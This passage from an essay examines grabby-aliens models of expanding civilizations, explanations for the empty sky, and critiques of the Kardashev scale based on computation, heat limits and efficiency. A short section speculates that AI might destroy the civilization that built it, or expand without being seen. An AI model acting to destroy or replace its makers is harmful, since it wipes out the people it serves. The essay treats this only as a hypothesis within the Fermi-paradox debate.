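The main argument for the model is that humanity seems to have arrived early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long. With n = 6, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce advanced life as one that stays habitable for 5 billion. Unless long-lived planets are unsuitable, nearly all advanced life should appear long after today.

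Grabby civilizations would remove the puzzle of why we seem to have appeared so early. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can arise in empty space, so anyone who sees an empty sky must be living before then. We looked early only in comparison with later civilizations that the expansion would prevent from existing, so the explanation doesn't require the future to cause the past.

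With the parameters in place, Hanson and colleagues simulated where and when grabby civilizations arise. They estimate that:

- Grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume.
- They arise in roughly one galaxy in a million.
- Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.
- If our descendants expand too, they will meet another such civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

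The paper gives speed and volume rather than power and doesn't mention Kardashev, but its figures can be converted to his scale. The galaxies in the model's count are mostly small, averaging a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars, so each civilization would end up with the equivalent of 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways. If it used all their starlight, it would rate 3.4 to 3.6. If it used a millionth, it would rate 2.8 to 3.0, so it could fall short of Type III even while holding far more than one galaxy.

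The model also applies to quiet civilizations, which stay small, as ours has so far. For us to expect that even one other has ever existed in our galaxy, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. For us to expect that one is active now, assuming each lasts a million years, the ratio must exceed 10 million. Hanson and his coauthors point out on their website, Grabby Aliens, that if quiet civilizations are common enough for us to find one nearby, very few ever expand, so our own chances of expanding are poor.

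### Could AI explain the silence?

AI matters to this debate partly because it makes expansion look easier. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of light speed. Its kinetic energy is 12.5 GWh, about what a square kilometer of space near Earth receives from the Sun in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover every star within 100 light years. A machine needs no life support on the journey, and a civilization can tolerate losing most of its probes.

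AI has also been proposed as the reason no civilization expands. The astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that civilizations may develop AI before they settle other planets, and that it destroys them. He calls this a possible "Great Filter", Hanson's term for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter becomes an expanding civilization.

An AI that destroyed its makers would not by itself explain an empty sky, because it might also be capable of replacing them. It would inherit their factories, and several of the motives for expansion that Armstrong and Sandberg list, such as spreading out to survive disasters or claiming resources before a rival does, would apply to it as well. From a distance, a galaxy full of its machines would look much like one that its makers had filled. AI can account for an empty sky only if it perishes along with its makers, has no interest in expanding, or expands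 without being seen.

Any of these could happen. A civilization might, for example, use a fairly limited AI to build weapons that wipe out both itself and the AI. But to explain the empty sky, such outcomes would have to occur nearly every time, before the first probes leave. Armstrong and Sandberg think the gap between acquiring dangerous technologies and launching probes could be as short as a few decades, and that some civilizations would settle their own planetary systems first. The empty sky is therefore weak evidence about whether AI tends to destroy its makers.

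The astronomer Sergei Popov has proposed a gentler version, in which civilizations hand their major decisions to AI and the AI sees no rational case for settling the Galaxy. Ivliev replies that sending out a few machines to observe, and to preserve life and knowledge, would be a precaution that takes few resources, so a rational AI would expand quietly, with small probes instead of Dyson swarms. He concludes that no old civilization within reach of us ever reached that stage, because its probes should otherwise be here.

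That conclusion is much too strong. *The Search for Technosignatures* rejects similar reasoning by Hart and others because we have barely looked for probes or traces of past visits. A 10-kilogram object drifting among the asteroids would be extremely hard to find. We can also learn less from not having seen an expansion if it is as quiet as Ivliev describes.

### Objections to the expansion models

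Hanson and colleagues use humanity's date as a sample of when grabby civilizations begin. Some critics will object that we are not grabby and may never be. Hanson and colleagues reply that if you could tell you would be able to jump 1.3 meters high on a strange planet, you would learn something about its gravity even if you never jumped. This reply works as long as a civilization's chance of becoming grabby doesn't depend on when it arose, which the model assumes.

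The claim that we are early is easier to dispute. It depends on planets around small, long-lived stars being habitable, but stellar flares, or having one side always face the star, may leave them barren. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, then with n = 6 we are still among the first 10.6% of advanced life, but that is not unusual enough to need a cosmic explanation. Hanson and colleagues reply that these hazards rule out small stars only if advanced life has to follow a path like Earth's, and that ocean worlds would avoid most of the hazards. Nobody knows whether ocean worlds can produce a technological civilization.

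Civilizations might also choose not to expand, because they fear that self-replicating probes would run out of control, because rapid growth has ruined others, or because they prefer efficiency to growth. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that every civilization, and every faction within it, would have to choose not to expand. As a civilization grows richer, smaller groups have the resources to launch probes. Some would want to spread their values. Others would want to escape their rulers, who might then send their own probes to stop them.

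This is a good answer to the claim that most civilizations stay at home, and the grabby model needs only a few exceptions. It is less convincing against quiet expansion. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, one center could send probes to every galaxy with instructions fixed in advance, and they accept that this could be almost invisible. Hanson and colleagues exclude such civilizations by definition, since a grabby civilization has to change how its territory looks.

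Finally, life may simply be rare. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord have argued that we are so uncertain about biology that we could plausibly be alone in the observable universe. The grabby model already assumes only one expanding civilization per million galaxies. If they were a million times rarer still, we would expect about one in the whole observable universe, and the sky would look empty however slowly it spread. A survey of 100,000 nearby galaxies can't distinguish between these cases, so the preference for grabby aliens over plain rarity rests on the argument from our early date. That argument is too uncertain to justify stating flatly, as Hanson and his coauthors do at the start of their Grabby Aliens website, that "Advanced aliens really are out there".

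## Objections to energy as the measure of a civilization

A civilization that spread using small probes and little power would rate low on the Kardashev scale, no matter how much it knew or how far it had gone. Since the 1990s, critics have proposed other measures, such as skill or efficiency. Others doubt that power use can keep growing for long.

### Small machines and cheap computation

In his book *Impossibility* (1998), the cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilizations by the smallest things they can control, rather than by how much energy they use. He labeled his types "minus" to distinguish them from Kardashev's.

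| Barrow's type | What the civilization controls | Humanity in 1998, according to Barrow |
|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its own size, as in building and mining | Reached long ago |
| II-minus | Genes | Reached in several respects |
| III-minus | Molecules and chemical bonds | Some abilities |
| IV-minus | Single atoms | Only just begun |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | A shaky hold |
| VI-minus | Elementary particles | Not yet |
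| Omega-minus | The structure of space and time | Not yet |

Barrow thought that technology had moved toward smaller scales because manipulating the world on a large scale "requires huge energy resources", while working on a small scale had proved cheaper. A civilization could therefore become far more capable without using more power.

Barrow's scale has no unit, so people can disagree widely about where a civilization belongs on it. Barrow credited humanity with shaky control of nuclei because of reactors and bombs. Gurses doesn't count reactors, because they change nuclei in bulk without putting any particular one into a chosen state. He does count laboratory control of single nuclear and electron spins, and so places humanity at VI-minus. *The Search for Technosignatures* finds almost no human mastery of anything smaller than nanotechnology. By contrast, disagreements about how to count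 humanity's energy barely change K.

In 2006 Robert Bradbury, who had proposed the Matrioshka brain, and Milan Ćirković made a similar objection, using bits as the unit. They started from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit means forcing a memory cell into a known state, whatever it held before. This removes disorder from the cell, and if the disorder leaves as heat at temperature T, the erasure takes at least k T ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A civilization with energy E can therefore erase at most E / (k T ln 2) bits. Since its computing depends on temperature and the quality of its machines as well as on energy, they argued that "we should either entirely abandon or significantly modify" Kardashev's classification.

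At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit is 2.9 × 10^-21 J. A Type II civilization with 10^26 W could then erase about 3.5 × 10^46 bits a second. But a fast logic gate of 2023 uses about 6.5 × 10^-16 J each time it switches. With such gates, the same civilization could perform only 1.5 × 10^41 switching events a second, about 230,000 times fewer. A civilization whose machines worked at the limit could match that rate with 4.4 × 10^20 W. It would compute just as much but rate 1.46 on the Kardashev scale, more than half a type lower.

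Colder machines could do even more computation with the same energy, but they would need a larger surface to radiate their heat. Gurses calculates that a sphere radiating 10^26 W at 300 kelvin needs a radius slightly smaller than that of Earth's orbit. At 3 kelvin, the minimum energy per bit is a hundred times lower, but the sphere's radius grows to about a quarter of a light year.

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing bits, so it doesn't strictly cap how much computing a given amount of energy allows. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run its steps backward, so it doesn't have to erase a bit at every step. It still has to erase bits to correct errors and clear its memory.

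Ćirković later defended Kardashev's scale. In *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* he treats it as a rule of thumb for searches, whose power values nobody should take literally, and argues that its great virtue is that it uses "the language of detectability". This is a good defense of how astronomers use the scale, because they can look for a star's worth of waste heat, and its spectrum would reveal the power and the temperature. They couldn't work out the civilization's efficiency from the heat alone, as Gurses points out, because they wouldn't know how many operations it performed with that power. But being easy to detect isn't the same as being advanced, so the defense doesn't support using the types to rank civilizations by progress.

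### Civilizations that wait or adapt

Because the Landauer limit falls with temperature, a joule could power more computing in a colder universe. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that this is why we see no aliens. Old civilizations may have spread, secured their resources and gone dormant until the universe cools. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals lie dormant through hot summers.

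The radiation left over from the Big Bang now has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. It will cool as space expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years the universe will approach a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. A joule used then could erase 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used now. Refrigeration can't provide the same gain today, because pumping heat out to warmer surroundings takes work.

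The aestivation hypothesis requires that some civilizations matured long before ours, took control of large regions, and kept both rivals and their own members from spending the resources early. They must also be nearly invisible while they wait. Sandberg and his coauthors expect that we would see one effect, a damping of natural processes that waste what these civilizations will later need. If such a civilization exists, it could own thousands of galaxies while using almost no power, and its Kardashev rating would be useless as a guide to its resources.

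In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that the gain from waiting rests on a hidden assumption that a computer can dump its disorder only into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of things that can take up more disorder, such as bodies at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can supply the power for erasing bits and push the disorder into the cold body until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits an ideal engine can erase depends only on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start. Waiting for the background radiation to cool doesn't increase that number, so it gains nothing.

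Bennett and his coauthors concede that waiting would help once a civilization controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it all to a single temperature. Even then, the civilization could delay that point by trapping some of the background radiation in a container and using it as another reservoir. The cooling of the universe is therefore a reason to take over more matter rather than go dormant. Both sides use simplified models of an expanding universe, and Bennett and his coauthors allow that a better model could undercut both arguments.

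Their reply removes the main reason for expecting advanced civilizations to be dormant now, but it doesn't make power a good measure of what a civilization has. In both accounts the scarce resource is a finite stock of order, and power is the rate at which a civilization uses it up. If two civilizations had equal stocks, the one that wasted its stock faster would have the higher K.

Other civilizations might use little power because they need little. *Qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* adds a second axis to Kardashev's scale, based on how a civilization deals with its environment. Class 0 uses the environment as it is, Class 1 changes it, Class 2 changes itself to fit, and Class 3 merges with it. A species that redesigned its bodies for a cold planet wouldn't need to warm the planet. Such adaptation is a plausible way to advance without using more energy, but the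 idea offers little help to people searching for other civilizations, because one that had merged with its surroundings would look like nature.

### Heat on a planet

For a civilization that stays on its planet, the problem with using more energy is heat. Nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat, which now adds only about 0.04 W to each square meter of Earth's surface. The modern Type I level of 10^16 W, spread over Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square meters, would add about 20 W per square meter. By comparison, greenhouse gases from human activity now add about 2.7 W per square meter, and doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add roughly 4 W.

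Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming by balancing the heat a planet receives against the heat it radiates. If Q is the added heat per square meter, S the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 W per square meter), A the share reflected (0.3) and T₀ the original temperature (288 kelvin), the warming ΔT is given by

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1.

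For 20 W this gives a little under 6 °C, not counting any further atmospheric changes the warming causes. Balbi and Lingam say that 6 °C of rapid warming could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. Humanity would therefore reach modern Type I and that threshold at about the same time if its energy came from nuclear or fossil fuels. If energy use grew at Kardashev's 1% a year from 2025, that would take about 630 years. Switching from fossil fuels to nuclear power would stop the carbon emissions but not this heating.

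Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth in energy use of about 1% a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which for humanity was around 1800. They also calculate that no civilization confined to such a planet can exceed a K of 0.85 to 0.9. That limit looks like a mistake, because a K of 0.9 means about 2 W of waste heat per square meter, which is less than greenhouse gases already add and would cause only 0.6 °C of warming under their own formula. They would get this limit if they left the heat a planet can tolerate in multiples of Earth's sunlight instead of converting it to watts. In their model, the 6 °C threshold corresponds to a K of almost exactly 1.0.

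Solar power is a partial exception. A solar panel adds heat only by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected, because the rest would have turned into heat anyway. Since Earth reflects about 30% of its sunlight, a perfectly black, 100% efficient panel would add 0.3 W of heat for each watt it delivered. At a more realistic 25% efficiency, it would add 1.2 W. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases 3 W for each watt delivered. Solar power therefore only delays the problem. At 25% efficiency, the panels for modern Type I would also cover nearly a quarter of the planet.

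The best answer to the heat objection is to move heavy industry into space. A Dyson swarm can radiate its waste heat without warming a planet, so the limit applies only to energy used on planets. The limit does make Type I an odd milestone, because a civilization that wanted to keep its planet comfortable would have good reason to move into space before reaching it.

A civilization can expand into space without using enormous amounts of power. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*, treat Kardashev's levels as a "luminosity limit", the most starlight a civilization could collect within a given region. They approximate this limit as E = R^1.5 × 10^13.4, where R is the region's radius in meters and E is energy in joules per year. A region ten times as wide allows about 32 times as much energy, but a civilization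 need not use it all. Because no machine is perfectly efficient, the useful output is always below the limit.

They compare the limit with ten scenarios for Earth 1,000 years from now, taken from an earlier paper in the series, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024). That paper combines political, economic, social and technological conditions, discards self-contradictory combinations, and works out what technology each remaining world would have. In Gurovich's summary, three of the worlds are stable without growth, two have collapsed, one oscillates and four are still growing.

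Only one of the ten scenarios by Haqq-Misra and his coauthors exceeds the modern energy threshold for a Type I civilization, and it rates about 1.15. In another, people have access to everything from Mercury to the outer edge of the solar system but use only about three times as much energy as we do now. These scenarios show that a civilization's territory can grow without a matching increase in energy use, although Kardashev's projection has usually led readers to expect the two to grow together. The scenarios are not forecasts, and all ten assume that humans remain one species and that Earth's biosphere survives, so they don't cover a future in which AI replaced us and had no use for the biosphere. Haqq-Misra and his coauthors allow that AI could make technology efficient so quickly that a civilization could keep developing without an exponentially growing energy supply.

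### Counting operations instead of watts

Two papers in 2026 tried to build efficiency into the scale. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates how much AI computing each type of civilization could support by multiplying its power, the share of that power used for computing, and the number of operations per joule. Sharma assumes 10^12 operations per joule for AI hardware in 2026. The results are easier to picture in "brain-equivalents" of 10^16 operations per second. That figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and using it doesn't imply that such a computer would be a mind.

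| Civilization | Power (W) | Brain-equivalents if all power went to computing |
|---|---|---|
| Earth today | 2 × 10^13 | 2 billion |
| Type I (modern) | 10^16 | 1 trillion |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Type III | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^33 |

Sharma concludes that physical capacity is not what limits machine cognition, since data centers used only about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024. This conclusion is too strong for 2026 hardware. On Sharma's figures, one brain-equivalent takes 10 kW, about four times the average person's share of the energy humanity uses. Even if we gave up heating, transport and farming, we could power only one brain-equivalent for every four people.

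More efficient hardware could quickly reduce the power that computing needs. With 2026 hardware, giving each of 10 billion people as much computing as one human brain would take 1% of the power of a Type I civilization, as the term is now defined. If hardware performed a hundred times as many operations per joule, the same computing would take 5% of the power humanity uses today.

Gurses's index combines the two routes. It counts "control operations", each of which sets one two-way feature of matter to a chosen value, such as a bit in memory or the direction of a spin. The index is K + B, where

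B = (1/10) log10(ε₀ / ε).

Here ε is the energy a civilization spends per operation, and ε₀ is 2.6 × 10^-23 J, the Landauer limit at the present temperature of the sky. B is zero for a civilization working at that limit and negative for a less efficient one. Humanity's computing has a K of 0.73 and a B of −0.78, for a total of −0.05.

Closing the efficiency gap would therefore raise the index by 0.78, compared with 0.27 for reaching modern Type I. Because the index is logarithmic, these increases correspond to factors of about 60 million and 500. Part of the efficiency gain would require operating near 3 kelvin, with enormous radiators to shed the heat. At 300 kelvin, better devices alone could still raise the index by 0.57, a factor of about half a million.

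Historical growth in computing has also come mostly from efficiency. Between ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, and El Capitan, a supercomputer of the 2020s, the energy per operation fell by a factor of about five trillion, while humanity's total power use rose only sixfold. Gurses attributes about 94% of the growth in humanity's computing capacity since 1950 to efficiency. Barrow's inward trend explains part of this, but making machines smaller doesn't lower the theoretical minimum energy for resetting a random bit. That requires at least k T ln 2 whether the bit is a large switch or a single atom.

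That common minimum energy per operation is also the best argument for keeping power in the measure. Efficiency can't improve past the minimum, at least for operations that erase information, but at any fixed efficiency, doubling the power doubles the number of operations. Going from today's power to Type II would add 1.27 to the index, more than closing the entire efficiency gap would. Humanity has much more to gain from better chips than from reaching Type I, but a civilization that had perfected its chips would still have reason to capture a star's output.

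### Power and value

Even a perfect count of operations would not measure whether they were worth performing. Gurses's index gives a random pattern the same score as a working machine with the same number of specified bits. Sharma's scale doesn't show who can use the computing power, and a few companies could control nearly all of it without changing the total.

Sandberg and his coauthors are more careful in the aestivation paper. They use information processing to measure how much value a civilization could create, but don't claim that the processing itself is valuable. Whether a civilization wants happiness, knowledge or something else, more resources will usually help it get more. This is a fair reason to care about energy use, but it applies equally to a civilization with terrible aims.

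Estimating how many good lives a civilization's power could support requires several further assumptions. The number of computations it can run on that power depends on its machines. Determining whether any of those computations amount to a person, and how many operations a person takes, requires a theory of the mind. Bostrom's count of potential lives used 10^17 operations a second per brain, so Sharma's figure of 10^16 would give ten times as many lives from the same computer. Neither the power nor the number of operations determines whether those lives would be happy, dull or miserable.

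SpaceX's goal of becoming a Type II civilization is therefore a goal about means. A Type II civilization could use the whole output of its star to support people who were glad to be alive, or to run minds that suffered without relief. The second civilization would be a worse outcome than a small, contented one that never got past 0.73 on the Kardashev scale, even though the scale would rank the second far higher.
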